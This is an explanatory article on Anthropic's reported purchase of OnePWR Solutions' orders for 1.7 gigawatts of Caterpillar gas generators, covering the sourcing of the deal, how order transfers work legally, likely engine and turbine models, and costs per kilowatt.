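# How Anthropic took over OnePWR Solutions' orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators

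## The deal, the companies and the equipment in brief

In late September 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators to power its data centers. The seller was OnePWR Solutions (also written OnePower), a power developer in San Antonio, Texas, which had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic took over the orders and the work of installing the machines. It did not buy OnePWR, and no OnePWR staff joined Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, takes these terms from the newspaper's November 8 report and notes that the 1.7-gigawatt figure comes from one person with knowledge of the deal. Both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. The location of the generators is unknown.

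The *Financial Times* called this the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Anthropic had earlier ordered 470 megawatts of equipment from ERock, a Houston company that specializes in on-site power systems, according to Energy Capital HTX's *ERock scores Anthropic deal, sees order backlog soar to $1.7B*.

A gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. It measures the rate at which a plant makes electricity or a data center uses it. Generators producing 1.7 gigawatts for an hour make 1.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The 1.7 gigawatts in OnePWR's orders is almost certainly nameplate capacity, the manufacturer's figure for the most the machines can produce. Actual output would be lower because an owner has to keep some generators as spares, stop others for maintenance and accept lower output at a hot or high-altitude site. OnePWR's orders come to a little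 more than twice the capacity of a 790-megawatt plant that the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä has an order for, which will run a new Texas data center without the grid, according to Magazine Industry USA's *Wärtsilä powers Texas data center with 790 MW engine plant*.

### OnePWR and the market for on-site power

OnePWR's business is on-site generation, or making electricity where it is used. This is also called behind-the-meter generation, because the power doesn't pass through the meter a utility uses to measure what a customer takes from the grid. *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (Garbien, Pogue and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's guide, lists natural gas, solar, batteries and fuel cells as the typical sources, sometimes in combination. The site may or may not also have a grid connection. Usage varies on whether a plant without one counts as behind the meter. *On-site Power Generation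 Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* (COMPASS Research Consortium, 2026), a University of Texas white paper, lists isolated and behind-the-meter systems as separate options.

Data center developers turn to on-site gas largely to save time. A big new load may need new lines and substations before the grid can carry it, and building them can take years. A developer that already has generators can start once fuel, permits and construction allow. Garbien and colleagues also cite resilience and protection from swings in market power prices as motives. At one of the sites that Oracle and OpenAI planned in Texas, a gas-powered microgrid (a small power network that can run by itself) would let operations begin possibly as soon as 2026, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*.

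In a press release of February 3, OnePWR Solutions (2026) described itself as a developer of turnkey plants, meaning that the customer receives a finished plant without managing the design, purchasing and construction. OnePWR would continue to own and operate the plant and would sell the output under a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from the generators' owner. The customer would pay for electricity over many years and would not have to finance the machines. According to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic first planned to be a customer of this kind but took over the orders instead. At the time of the release, David Coker was OnePWR's chief executive and Antti Ekqvist was its chief commercial officer.

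The February release mostly advertised OnePWR's inventory. The company had more than 400 megawatts of generating equipment ready to install, together with the balance of plant, which is everything a power station needs besides the generators. It expected more than 800 additional megawatts over the following 24 months and aimed to start commercial operation at several plants in 2026 and 2027. Coker argued that equipment alone would not solve customers' power problems, and that OnePWR's engineering, procurement and construction team was the other half of its offering. The release mentioned no finished plant, named no customer and ended with an address for inquiries about current inventory, so some of the equipment probably still had no buyer. It is hard to tell how much OnePWR had built by then.

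The February figures add up to about 1.2 gigawatts, half a gigawatt less than Anthropic reportedly took over less than eight months later. Timing may explain part of the difference. OnePWR was counting deliveries up to early 2028, whereas Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, expects Anthropic's generators to become available within two years of November 2026, which would include most of 2028. The two totals may also cover different machines, since the February release does not identify the manufacturer.

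Early orders are valuable because of lead time, the time between order and delivery. A manufacturer can build only so many machines a year. When orders arrive faster than it can fill them, its backlog of accepted but undelivered orders grows, and new buyers wait longer. ERock's backlog, for example, grew by about 1,000 percent in a year to roughly $1.7 billion. A company that takes over a two-year-old order can also keep that order's place in line if the manufacturer agrees.

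Ordering generators before finding a customer for the power is risky, but it has worked for at least one other developer. Argus reports that Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1, secured scarce turbines years before it signed customers for a 2.67-gigawatt gas project in west Texas. Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, called the early buying "critical" to a deal with Chevron and Microsoft. OnePWR still had to find the money to finish paying for its generators, and it passed the orders on to Anthropic.

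It also had many competitors. S&P Global lists Crusoe, Scale Microgrid Solutions and Caterpillar itself among the companies trying to get power to data centers quickly, and oilfield services firms have entered the same market. Halliburton has a partnership with VoltaGrid, a supplier of gas-powered microgrids. Scale Microgrid Solutions, which entered the data center business only in 2025, is building a project it expects to have running in less than two years.

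### The March 2026 announcement with Caterpillar and Vero3

In March 2026 OnePWR announced a collaboration with Caterpillar and Vero3, a company that stores carbon dioxide underground. The plan, as Caterpillar (2026) set it out, was to supply data centers from gas-fired plants with batteries alongside, to capture carbon dioxide from the plants and to bury it permanently. Each company had its own part:

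- Caterpillar would contribute generating equipment and controls. It would also lead the front-end engineering and design of the capture system, the early stage that settles what a project will consist of and roughly what it will cost.
- OnePWR would build, own and operate the power plants and sell round-the-clock electricity under long-term arrangements.
- Vero3 would develop, own and operate the capture and storage infrastructure, and would manage the business of turning the resulting tax credits into money.

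The partners expected to launch the first project in 2026, beginning with a 500-megawatt site for prime power, which is a customer's main supply rather than its backup. The announcement was a statement of intent, in which the three companies said they "intend to collaborate on the design" of the system. It included no location, customer or price.

Even so, it shows that six months before the Anthropic deal, Caterpillar was willing to present OnePWR publicly as a partner, and that OnePWR still planned to own its plants and make its money by selling electricity. It is unclear whether the 500-megawatt site was going to use any of the generators that Anthropic later took over, or what has become of the project. Stan's account of the September deal doesn't mention Vero3 or carbon capture.

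### Caterpillar and its dealers

Caterpillar, best known for its construction and mining machines, is also a large manufacturer of power equipment and has a separate Power & Energy division. It makes natural gas and diesel engines under its own name and gas turbines through a subsidiary, Solar Turbines. The company's total sales and revenues in 2025 were $67.6 billion.

OnePWR was one of several developers that Caterpillar had lined up to put this equipment into data centers. In 2025, Caterpillar and Hunt Energy agreed to deploy up to 1 gigawatt across North America over several years, starting with a project in Texas, according to Dallas Innovates' *Caterpillar and Hunt Energy Ink Agreement to Deliver 1GW*. Caterpillar described this deal much as it did the one with OnePWR, including a first project that would lay the groundwork for expansion abroad.

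Caterpillar sells most of its equipment through dealers, independent companies with their own territories. A dealer takes the customer's order and handles the sale. For a power plant, the dealer usually also helps start up the machines, keeps spare parts, and sends technicians to service and overhaul the machines long after delivery. Caterpillar's lending arm, Cat Financial, can finance a purchase. If a developer has signed with a dealer rather than the factory, anyone who wants to take over the developer's contract has to deal with the dealer too. Stan describes OnePWR's orders as orders from Caterpillar and doesn't mention a dealer, so it is unclear who the other party to the contracts was.

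### Engines and turbines

A generator set is an engine or turbine joined to an electrical generator and sold as one unit. The engine or turbine supplies rotation, which the generator turns into electricity.

A reciprocating engine is a piston engine, like the one in a car but far larger. Gas and air enter a cylinder, a piston compresses the mixture, a spark ignites it, and the expanding gas pushes the piston back. The pistons turn a crankshaft, which drives the generator. A gas turbine burns fuel in a continuous flow of air. A compressor draws in air and squeezes it, burners add fuel and light it, and the hot gas spins rows of blades fixed to a shaft. Part of the shaft's power drives the compressor, and the rest drives the generator.

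Gas engines for this kind of work usually produce a few megawatts each, though the 42 in Wärtsilä's 790-megawatt plant produce nearly 19 megawatts each. Turbines range from a few megawatts to several hundred. A plant made of many small engines loses little output when one stops, and it can match changing demand by switching units on and off, but it has many machines to maintain. Turbines produce more power in a given space and have fewer moving parts. Small ones tend to burn more fuel than a good engine for the same electricity, and their output drops noticeably in hot weather.

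Generators at an AI data center need to respond quickly because demand can jump or fall sharply as computing jobs start and stop. Caterpillar recommends its G3516 gas engine sets for on-site use at data centers because they start quickly, follow changes in load and can run continuously, according to Dallas Innovates' *North Texas’ Caterpillar Partners on Massive Project for AI Hyperscale Infrastructure*. Daniel J. Shapiro, chief executive of AIP, which is developing that project, plans to add batteries to smooth out the rapid swings. Caterpillar also supplies turbines for data centers. According to a report from the trade show Power Generation Engineering & Construction, Caterpillar's Solar Turbines and GE Vernova are the suppliers for a 361-megawatt gas plant at a Texas site developed by Crusoe. The site is thought to be the first in the Stargate program of OpenAI and its partners.

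Press accounts do not make clear whether Anthropic is getting turbines or piston engines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* mentions turbines in its headline but opens with "gas-fired generators", which could mean either. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, calls them "heavy-duty" generators, as does Hong. That term does not identify the type, because turbine makers use it for their largest class of machine, which utilities buy for big power stations and Caterpillar does not make. Supplying 1.7 gigawatts would take 680 engines of 2.5 megawatts each, or fewer than 60 turbines of 30 megawatts each. OnePWR may also have ordered some of both.

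## How the generator orders passed from OnePWR to Anthropic

Anthropic approached OnePWR as a possible electricity customer and later took over its generator orders. The only detailed account is the *Financial Times* report of November 8, 2026. Other evidence supports parts of that account, but the newspaper is the only source for some steps.

### From the first order to the takeover

The *Financial Times* report gives the 1.7-gigawatt total and dates OnePWR's orders to two years earlier, or about the autumn of 2024. OnePWR had almost certainly placed large orders with someone, because by February 2026 it was advertising equipment in stock and further deliveries. Its joint announcement with Caterpillar the next month makes Caterpillar a likely manufacturer. *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, adds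 that OnePWR ordered before a recent rise in prices.

OnePWR then needed outside money to complete the purchase. Press accounts don't report how much it had already paid, how much it still owed or whether it had missed a payment. It may have been close to default, or it may have put down a deposit and looked for the rest of the money later, as many power developers do.

Such a gap is common because a developer has to pay long before it earns anything. A manufacturer usually wants a deposit at signing and further installments while it builds the machines. A developer that orders $100 million of generators might pay $10 million at signing and owe another $40 million eighteen months later, before the machines leave the factory. It also has to pay for foundations, electrical equipment and labor. Banks will often lend against a power plant once a financially strong customer has signed a long-term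 contract, since the customer's payments will repay the loan. A developer that orders first and looks for customers later may have no such contract when the installments fall due.

Anthropic first planned to buy power from OnePWR, according to the *Financial Times*. No second source describes this plan, but it fits OnePWR's business model. A signed contract could have given OnePWR the customer it needed, and might have let it borrow the money it lacked. It is not public when the plan changed or which company proposed the change.

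The *Financial Times* dates the agreement to late September. Reece (2026), on a personal blog, quotes Reuters' summary that Anthropic "bought commitments" for the generators. This wording is more exact than the headlines about buying generators, since many of the machines were probably still unbuilt. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 expects deliveries to begin soon and continue over two years (*Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电*, 2026).

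Anthropic also received the engineering and construction capability to install the generators. It is unclear what this included, because engineering capability consists mostly of people and OnePWR's staff did not move to Anthropic. Anthropic may have taken over OnePWR's plant designs and its contracts with outside engineers and builders, or OnePWR's own team may do the work for a fee. ServerNews reports something close to the second arrangement, with OnePWR helping to install the equipment at Anthropic's data centers. The other accounts do not mention a continuing role for OnePWR, so ServerNews may have inferred it from the same facts.

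### What is confirmed and what is not

Neither company has publicly confirmed the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the *Financial Times*' account, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). Bloomberg and *Fortune* asked both companies for comment and received no immediate reply. Many articles followed, but they add little evidence because nearly all of them repeat the *Financial Times*.

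The companies' silence isn't evidence against the report. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US securities law gives companies doing so good reason to avoid public statements outside their registration documents. OnePWR may have signed a confidentiality agreement, as sellers in private deals usually do.

Anthropic's registration documents neither confirm the deal nor count against it. In the amended version of November 2, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in commitments as of and after September 30, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It did not name OnePWR or say whether the total included any generator orders. A $3.4 billion commitment would be less than 0.4 percent of that total, which could easily include it without a separate mention. The same document describes planned data centers with on-site gas generation where Anthropic will bear the fuel costs.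 *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not connect those arrangements to OnePWR either.

The best evidence from outside the newspaper is a short notice by Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR. The bank listed a $3.4 billion sale of OnePWR's power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab", according to Hong. The notice did not name Anthropic or give the capacity, but it is first-hand evidence that OnePWR made a sale of this size to an AI company. The bank and the newspaper are almost certainly describing the same transaction, because it is very unlikely that OnePWR made two $3.4 billion deals with AI companies at about the same time.

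The price and the general type of buyer are therefore fairly certain. The price may not have two independent sources, though, because the *Financial Times* could have taken it from the notice. Anthropic's identity as the buyer, the plan to buy electricity and the terms on staff all depend on the newspaper's reporting. The capacity is even less certain, because it comes from one anonymous person.

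### Whether a "platform" can be a set of orders

The two accounts seem at first to disagree, because the bank described the sale of a "power generation platform", which sounds like the sale of a business, while the *Financial Times* described a buyer taking over orders but not the business itself.

The two descriptions can both be accurate. "Platform" has no fixed legal meaning, and bankers use it loosely for a group of assets that a buyer can use and expand. The word also makes a sale sound more substantial than a list of purchase orders would. OnePWR's platform could have consisted of the Caterpillar orders, any machines already delivered, plant designs and construction contracts. The notice describes OnePWR as the seller, which fits the newspaper's statement that Anthropic did not buy OnePWR itself.

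The sale of a subsidiary would fit both descriptions well. Developers often put a project's contracts into a separate subsidiary so that lenders and investors can deal with that project alone. If OnePWR had placed the generator orders in a subsidiary with no employees, it could have sold that subsidiary to Anthropic, which would then control the orders, while OnePWR kept its name and staff. A banker could fairly call this the sale of a platform. It is not publicly known whether OnePWR had such a subsidiary.

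The $3.4 billion may include obligations that Anthropic took on as well as cash it paid OnePWR, because advisers often count both when they state the value of a deal. If OnePWR still owed Caterpillar most of the generators' purchase price, a large share of the $3.4 billion may go to Caterpillar over the next two years, and OnePWR could have received far less than that total.

### The date of the notice

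Hong dates Piper Sandler's notice to late September, which matches the *Financial Times*. But the web address Hong links to ends in 20260901, or September 1, 2026.

Another of the bank's notices helps to interpret these digits. Piper Sandler's *Premiere, Inc* (2026), about an unrelated deal, gives the full date, August 7, 2026, in the page heading but only "08/26", for August 2026, in the text below. A notice in the same style for a September deal would show "09/26", which a reader could easily mistake for September 26. This may be how the notice came to have a late-September date, but that is a guess, and it would not explain the newspaper's date if that came from someone who knew about the deal.

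A version of Piper Sandler's list of recent transactions covering September 4 to October 15 has no entry for OnePWR. This would fit the bank having dated the deal September 1, but it is weak evidence because the list omits a Ready Capital financing dated September 28 and a First Internet Bancorp financing dated September 10, both of which the bank shows elsewhere on its site.

The companies may have signed the deal on September 1 and closed it later that month, or the bank may have used September 1 as a placeholder date for a confidential transaction. The deal can therefore safely be dated to September 2026, and late September is the best available estimate of when the companies agreed to it.

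Piper Sandler's wording is only weak evidence that the deal has closed. On its transaction list, the bank usually calls a pending deal an "announced" sale and a completed one a "sale", and Hong's paraphrase of the OnePWR notice doesn't include "announced". But neither party had announced anything, so the bank would probably have left the word out even if the deal were still pending.

### How a company can transfer an equipment order

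OnePWR's contracts are not public. What follows is general US practice, and the actual terms may differ.

A generator order is a contract that gives the buyer the right to receive the machine and the duty to pay for it. To take over the order, a new buyer needs the right to delivery, and the manufacturer needs to know who will pay. There are three common ways to arrange this.

| Method | What the new buyer gets | Whether the manufacturer must agree | Whether the first buyer still owes the money |
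|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The first buyer's rights, usually with a promise to perform its duties | Usually, because most large equipment contracts require consent | Yes, unless the manufacturer releases it |
| Novation | The first buyer's place in the contract, including its duties | Always | No |
| Sale of a subsidiary that holds the order | Ownership of the company that placed the order | Only if the contract restricts a change of ownership | Only if it guaranteed the subsidiary's payments |

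Section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions, sets the basic rules for assigning a contract for the sale of goods. Every US state except Louisiana has adopted the part of the code on sales, with some local variations. A contract for generators would normally fall under it even if the manufacturer also agreed to help start them up, because courts generally look at the main purpose of a contract that covers both goods and services. A separate contract to design and build a power station would more likely fall under ordinary contract law.

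Under section 2-210, a buyer can generally assign its rights without asking the seller. It cannot do so if the contract forbids it, or if the change would materially alter the seller's duty, increase its burden or risk, or reduce its chance of being paid. Replacing OnePWR with Anthropic would probably improve Caterpillar's chance of being paid. But it could add to Caterpillar's burden if Anthropic wanted the machines at a different site, to a different specification or on different dates.

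A buyer can usually get someone else to perform its duties, including the duty to pay, but it remains liable for them. If OnePWR had simply assigned its orders and Anthropic had then failed to pay, Caterpillar could still have pursued OnePWR for the money. Anthropic would also have been liable, because a company that accepts a general assignment of a contract normally promises to perform the duties in it. Both OnePWR and Caterpillar could have enforced that promise.

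When someone else takes over the buyer's duties, the seller may also treat the change as a reason to demand assurance that the new party will perform. If it doesn't receive adequate assurance within a reasonable time, up to a maximum of 30 days, it may treat the contract as broken. In a deal of this size, the assurance might be a bank guarantee, a larger deposit or a parent company's promise to pay.

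These rules mostly matter when a contract doesn't address assignment, which is rare for expensive machinery. Manufacturers commonly forbid assignment without their written consent. Under the code, if a clause prohibits only assignment of "the contract", courts will usually interpret it as barring the buyer from handing over its duties but not from assigning its rights. A well-drafted clause restricts both. Even if a clause could be interpreted favorably, a company about to pay billions of dollars would not want to rely on that, since it needs the manufacturer's cooperation for years afterward.

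In a novation, the manufacturer, the old buyer and the new buyer sign an agreement that puts the new buyer in the old one's place. The old buyer has no further duties, and the new buyer can deal directly with the manufacturer on delivery dates, changes and warranty claims. The manufacturer can ask for something in return, such as a fee, a new payment schedule or a higher price. OnePWR was short of money, so release from the remaining payments would have been valuable. Novation therefore seems the most likely method if OnePWR held the orders directly. Press descriptions of Anthropic "taking over" the orders would fit any of the three methods.

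If OnePWR ordered through a Caterpillar dealer, the dealer would have to consent to the transfer. Caterpillar's agreement could matter too, because it controls the dealer's place in the production schedule. If the generators moved to another dealer's territory, the parties would have to decide who installs and services them.

Generators that had already arrived would need different paperwork, because a developer that owns a generator outright can sell it without the manufacturer's permission. The buyer would still want to check that the warranty carries over. OnePWR had more than 400 megawatts in stock in February, so part of the deal may have been an ordinary sale of goods, but it is not known whether that stock was among the 1.7 gigawatts.

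Before signing, a careful buyer would ask the manufacturer to confirm in writing that the order is still valid, how much the first buyer has paid and when delivery is due, because a company that takes over a contract generally takes over its existing problems. If OnePWR had missed an installment, for example, Caterpillar could have raised that against Anthropic. The buyer would also check whether any lender has a claim on the orders or the machines. A developer that borrowed to pay its deposit may have pledged the order as security, and the lender would then have to release its claim.

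### Deposits, staged payments and reserved slots

How much a developer could lose on an unfinished order depends largely on its deposit and the cancellation terms. Large equipment contracts typically set cancellation charges that rise as the work progresses. A buyer that cancels soon after signing may lose only its deposit, but canceling shortly before delivery may cost most of the price, especially if the manufacturer has built the machine to the buyer's specification.

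Manufacturers write these schedules partly because the default rule favors buyers. Under section 2-718 of the code, a buyer that breaches the contract before delivery can recover most of its deposit if the contract sets no damages. The seller may keep 20 percent of the contract's value or $500, whichever is smaller, plus any losses it can prove. On an order worth millions, the smaller amount is $500. The losses may also be small when prices are rising, since the manufacturer can often sell the machine to someone else for more.

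Rising prices also make an old order worth selling. If a developer has the right to buy a generator for $1 million and the same machine now costs $1.3 million, the order is worth about $300,000 to another buyer, plus the value of an earlier delivery date. If the developer cannot pay and the manufacturer cancels, the developer loses that gain and some or all of its deposit. It does better by selling the order before the next installment is due. If ServerNews is right that OnePWR ordered before prices rose, OnePWR was probably in this position.

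A reserved production slot is a weaker claim than an order. The customer pays to hold a place in the manufacturer's schedule and has until a set date to sign a purchase contract. The manufacturer may count the payment toward the price if the customer signs, and may keep it if the customer doesn't. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, reports slot reservations separately from firm orders for this reason. The terms, including whether a customer can transfer its slot, are usually confidential.

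Manufacturers have reason to limit such transfers. If anyone could reserve a slot and resell it, traders could fill the schedule with reservations for machines they never meant to use. The manufacturer would then know less about who its real customers were and where the equipment was going, and traders would get the profit from scarce slots.

Press accounts consistently describe OnePWR's contracts with Caterpillar as orders or commitments. "Commitments" is broad enough to include reserved slots, so some of the 1.7 gigawatts may have been less firm than the rest. Anthropic mainly has to keep paying for firm orders, but it would still have to agree on a purchase contract for any reserved slots, perhaps at today's prices.

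### What each company gains and risks

OnePWR gets out of a purchase that it could not finish paying for alone. If the orders had risen in value, it may have made a profit without building a plant. In exchange, it gives up the income it hoped to earn from selling electricity for many years. It also gives up a great deal of equipment, which was its main attraction because customers can find engineers more easily than generators. The 1.7 gigawatts is more than all the capacity it advertised in February, so it may have little left to offer new customers unless it had ordered more than it announced. If Anthropic pays it to install the machines, it would have work for a few years. The worst outcome for OnePWR would be an assignment without a release, which would leave it liable for the payments after giving up the generators.

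If the original delivery dates still hold, Anthropic won't have to wait for Caterpillar to fit another large order into its production schedule, according to Tom's Hardware. It may also benefit from older prices, although OnePWR would have known what its orders were worth and could have charged Anthropic for the difference.

Taking over the orders carries risks for Anthropic because OnePWR chose the machines for its own plants, before anyone knew which Anthropic data centers would use them. Emissions limits, altitude, summer temperatures and the type of grid connection differ from site to site, and changing a specification late in production can be expensive or cause a delay. Anthropic also takes on whatever remedies OnePWR negotiated for late delivery. These are often a limited payment for each week of delay, which may be tiny compared with the cost of a data center full of idle chips. If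 a site falls behind schedule, Anthropic will have to pay for generators it cannot yet use. It could probably resell them while supply remains tight, if its contract allows.

For Caterpillar, the main attraction of the transfer is a buyer that can pay, because 1.7 gigawatts is a lot of equipment to have on order with a developer that is short of money. Caterpillar would keep the sale without a cancellation or a dispute over deposits. It would also gain a direct relationship with a fast-growing user of electricity.

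By consenting, though, Caterpillar could have given up a chance to sell the same production capacity at current prices, perhaps to a customer already waiting, if OnePWR defaulted. Its bargaining position depended on how close OnePWR was to default. As long as OnePWR kept up its payments, Caterpillar had to honor the orders, and refusing to approve a new buyer might only have pushed OnePWR toward selling electricity to Anthropic as first planned. If OnePWR was about to miss a payment, Caterpillar could have asked for much more in return for its consent. No published account describes Caterpillar's part in the talks or any payment it received for agreeing.

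### Earlier transfers of generator and turbine orders

The US power industry has had a large resale market before. Developers ordered large numbers of gas turbines around 2000, when wholesale electricity prices were high and manufacturers had long waiting lists. Prices then fell, lenders cut back on financing, and many of the planned plants were no longer worth building. Developers canceled orders, paid to delay deliveries and sold unused turbines to other power companies. Many took heavy losses because they were all trying to get rid of the same kind of equipment at once.

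OnePWR sold its orders in the opposite conditions, when machines were scarce and the buyer was in a hurry. The earlier episode still shows that a place in the production schedule can be a risky investment, because an order is worth more than its contract price only while new machines are scarce. If demand for data centers weakened, a company with orders it didn't need could owe large installments and find few buyers.

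Order transfers are more routine in aviation. An airline that has ordered a new aircraft will often assign its right to buy it to a leasing company, which pays the manufacturer on delivery and rents the aircraft back to the airline. The manufacturer signs a consent that sets out which rights pass to the leasing company and which stay with the airline. The legal tools are much the same as for a generator, but the airline still gets to use the aircraft, while OnePWR has given up the generators.

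Well-documented cases of an AI company taking over another company's generator orders before Anthropic did are hard to find. The closest recent deal may be Elon Musk's $1 billion purchase of APR Energy, which ServerNews mentions in its article on Anthropic. APR Energy owns a fleet of mobile gas and diesel generators, and Musk bought it to power new data centers for the AI company xAI. That purchase also avoided the wait for new equipment, but Musk acquired a company and its existing generators rather than orders for new ones.

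## What the $3.4 billion bought

No published account names the generator model OnePWR ordered, and the press descriptions fit both piston engines and turbines. Stan, relaying the *Financial Times*, mentions only "large generators". The Tom's Hardware headline refers to a turbine, but this is weak evidence that OnePWR ordered turbines, because people outside the power industry often call any large gas generator a turbine.

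OnePWR's other dealings with Caterpillar don't settle the question, because Caterpillar (2026) offered natural gas and diesel generating equipment as well as gas turbines for their joint project of March 2026.

The generators are somewhat more likely to be piston engines than turbines. A reporter who knew that OnePWR had ordered turbines would probably have called them that or named Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines, since the turbine shortage has been a big story. But this is only an inference from the reporter's wording.

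### Caterpillar engines that would fit

The most obvious candidates are in Caterpillar's 3500 series. The G in a model name stands for gas, and the last two digits are the number of cylinders, so a G3516 has 16 and a G3520 has 20.

Manufacturers rate the same engine differently for different jobs. A continuous rating is the output an engine can sustain around the clock. A standby rating is the output it can produce for a limited time when the main supply fails, and it is usually higher. For a plant that powers a data center all year, the continuous rating is the right one to use.

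The G3520K has a continuous rating of about 2,550 kilowatts and turns at most 46.0 percent of the energy in its gas into electricity, according to Caterpillar's *Gas to Power*. Most of the rest leaves as heat. The G3520H's figures are slightly lower, at about 2,500 kilowatts and 45.3 percent, according to Caterpillar's *GAS JUST GOT FASTER*.

The K series was new when OnePWR placed its orders. Caterpillar introduced it in late 2024 with a High Response version, the G3520K HR, and planned four more models for the following year. The HR starts faster than earlier models, accepts larger loads and reaches full output sooner, according to OEM Off-Highway's *G3500K Series Gas Generator Series*. OnePWR could have ordered this version or the older H. Manufacturers sometimes let customers switch to a newer model before production begins. The K series has a system that monitors fluids, temperature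 and gas pressure and can shut the engine down automatically, which would be useful to an owner with several hundred engines.

The G3520 version of Caterpillar's Fast Response generator produces 3.1 megawatts and can take on load from a cold start in under 10 seconds, according to IronPros' *Caterpillar Introduces 3.1 MW Fast Response Natural-Gas Generator for Critical Power Needs*. Caterpillar compares this to the performance of diesel generators, the usual choice for backup power. It markets the machine for standby use and for programs that pay customers to use less grid power at busy times.

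The smaller G3516 Fast Response has a standby rating of 1,500 kilowatts. Caterpillar's *Cat® Natural Gas Gensets* lists it as certified under US emissions rules for non-emergency stationary engines. Caterpillar recommended this type of engine for on-site power at AIP's data center project, so the standby rating does not limit it to backup use. Its continuous output would probably be lower than 1,500 kilowatts.

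The deal is unlikely to include Caterpillar's largest gas engine, a 10-megawatt model. Caterpillar stopped making it in 2022 and is resuming production, according to Owens (2026), in *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off*. The engine was out of production when OnePWR placed its orders, so it could be part of the deal only if Caterpillar later agreed to substitute it for smaller engines.

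### Solar turbines that would fit

Solar Turbines builds machines for factories, pipelines, oil fields and power plants. Three of its Titan models would suit a large on-site plant. The Titan 130 produces about 16.5 megawatts, the Titan 250 about 23 and the Titan 350 about 38. Their electrical efficiency ranges from about 36 percent for the smallest to about 40 percent for the largest. Turbines of this size typically take several minutes to reach full output from a standstill.

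A slow start matters little in a plant that runs all the time. The owner can keep more machines running than it needs, or use batteries to cover the minutes before another turbine is ready. Fuel use matters more, because a turbine with 37 percent efficiency burns about 24 percent more gas than an engine with 46 percent efficiency to make the same electricity. If the whole 1.7 gigawatts ran at an average of 80 percent of capacity and gas cost $4 per million British thermal units, the extra gas would cost between $80 million and $100 million a year. Anthropic has agreed to pay fuel costs at some of its planned gas-powered data centers, so it may have to cover that difference.

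These efficiencies are for turbines on their own. An owner can add equipment that uses the hot exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. This raises efficiency considerably but costs more and takes longer to build.

### How many machines make 1.7 gigawatts

The number of machines depends almost entirely on the model. Each count below is 1.7 gigawatts divided by the machine's rated output, with no [spare units](#) included. The counts are illustrations, since OnePWR may have ordered none of these models.

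| Machine | Type | Rated output of one unit | Electrical efficiency | Units for 1.7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3516 Fast Response | Piston engine | 1.5 MW (standby) | – | 1,134 |
| G3520H | Piston engine | 2.5 MW (continuous) | 45.3% | 680 |
| G3520K | Piston engine | 2.55 MW (continuous) | 46.0% | 667 |
| G3520 Fast Response | Piston engine | 3.1 MW (standby) | – | 549 |
| Titan 130 | Gas turbine | About 16.5 MW | About 36% | About 100 |
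| Titan 250 | Gas turbine | About 23 MW | About 39% | About 74 |
| Titan 350 | Gas turbine | About 38 MW | About 40% | About 45 |

A fleet of 667 G3520K engines would have 13,340 cylinders, with spark plugs and valves that need regular replacement. Anthropic would need technicians on site all year, or a long service contract with a Caterpillar dealer. But a single engine failure would remove only 0.15 percent of its capacity, compared with more than 2 percent if one of 45 Titan 350s failed.

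Anthropic could also divide the engines among several data centers in almost any proportion, which would help if it had not yet decided where to put them all. Each turbine produces more power, so turbines can't be divided as finely, but 45 of them could still serve a few large sites.

### What $2,000 per kilowatt covers

Power companies compare the cost of plants by dividing price by capacity. Here, $3.4 billion divided by 1.7 million kilowatts is $2,000 per kilowatt. Both inputs are round numbers, so if the price was between $3.35 billion and $3.45 billion and the capacity between 1.65 and 1.75 gigawatts, the figure could be anywhere from about $1,910 to $2,090. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a 2.55-megawatt engine with its share of everything else in the deal would cost about $5.1 million.

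The $2,000 is not the price of a generator, because the deal covers several things at once:

- **The generators.** This includes whatever OnePWR had already paid Caterpillar, if Anthropic reimbursed it, and whatever was still due.
- **Balance of plant.** This includes transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment, exhaust systems and controls. Anthropic may have received some of the stock that OnePWR Solutions advertised in February.
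- **Engineering and construction.** A builder has to design the plant, pour foundations, set the machines in place and connect them.
- **A payment to OnePWR.** Anthropic may have paid extra for an early place in Caterpillar's production schedule and for any rise in the machines' value since 2024.

It is unclear how much construction the price includes. Chang describes the engineering and construction services needed to install the generators, which suggests that Anthropic has paid for the work itself. Hong mentions the "capabilities" needed to install them, which could mean only designs, contracts and access to a builder. In that case, Anthropic would still have to pay a large construction bill, and the finished plants would cost well over $2,000 per kilowatt. Either way, the price probably excludes land, gas pipelines and grid connections, since these depend on sites that OnePWR had no reason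 to know.

### Comparison with other prices

Manufacturers rarely publish what large customers pay, so a comparison has to rely on dealers' listings, government estimates and executives' remarks.

The equipment dealer USP&E Global has offered 16 unused 2-megawatt MTU gas generator sets, made in 2020, for $1.41 million each, or $705 per kilowatt. The price includes a container for each set but not installation. It is a poor guide to what Caterpillar charges in 2026, because the sets have been in storage for years and run at 50 hertz, while the US grid runs at 60. The same dealer has listed 14.8 megawatts of even older unused Wärtsilä sets for $8.05 million, or about $540 per kilowatt if the price covers the whole lot. With demand high this year, a new 60-hertz set with a warranty would almost certainly cost more per kilowatt than either.

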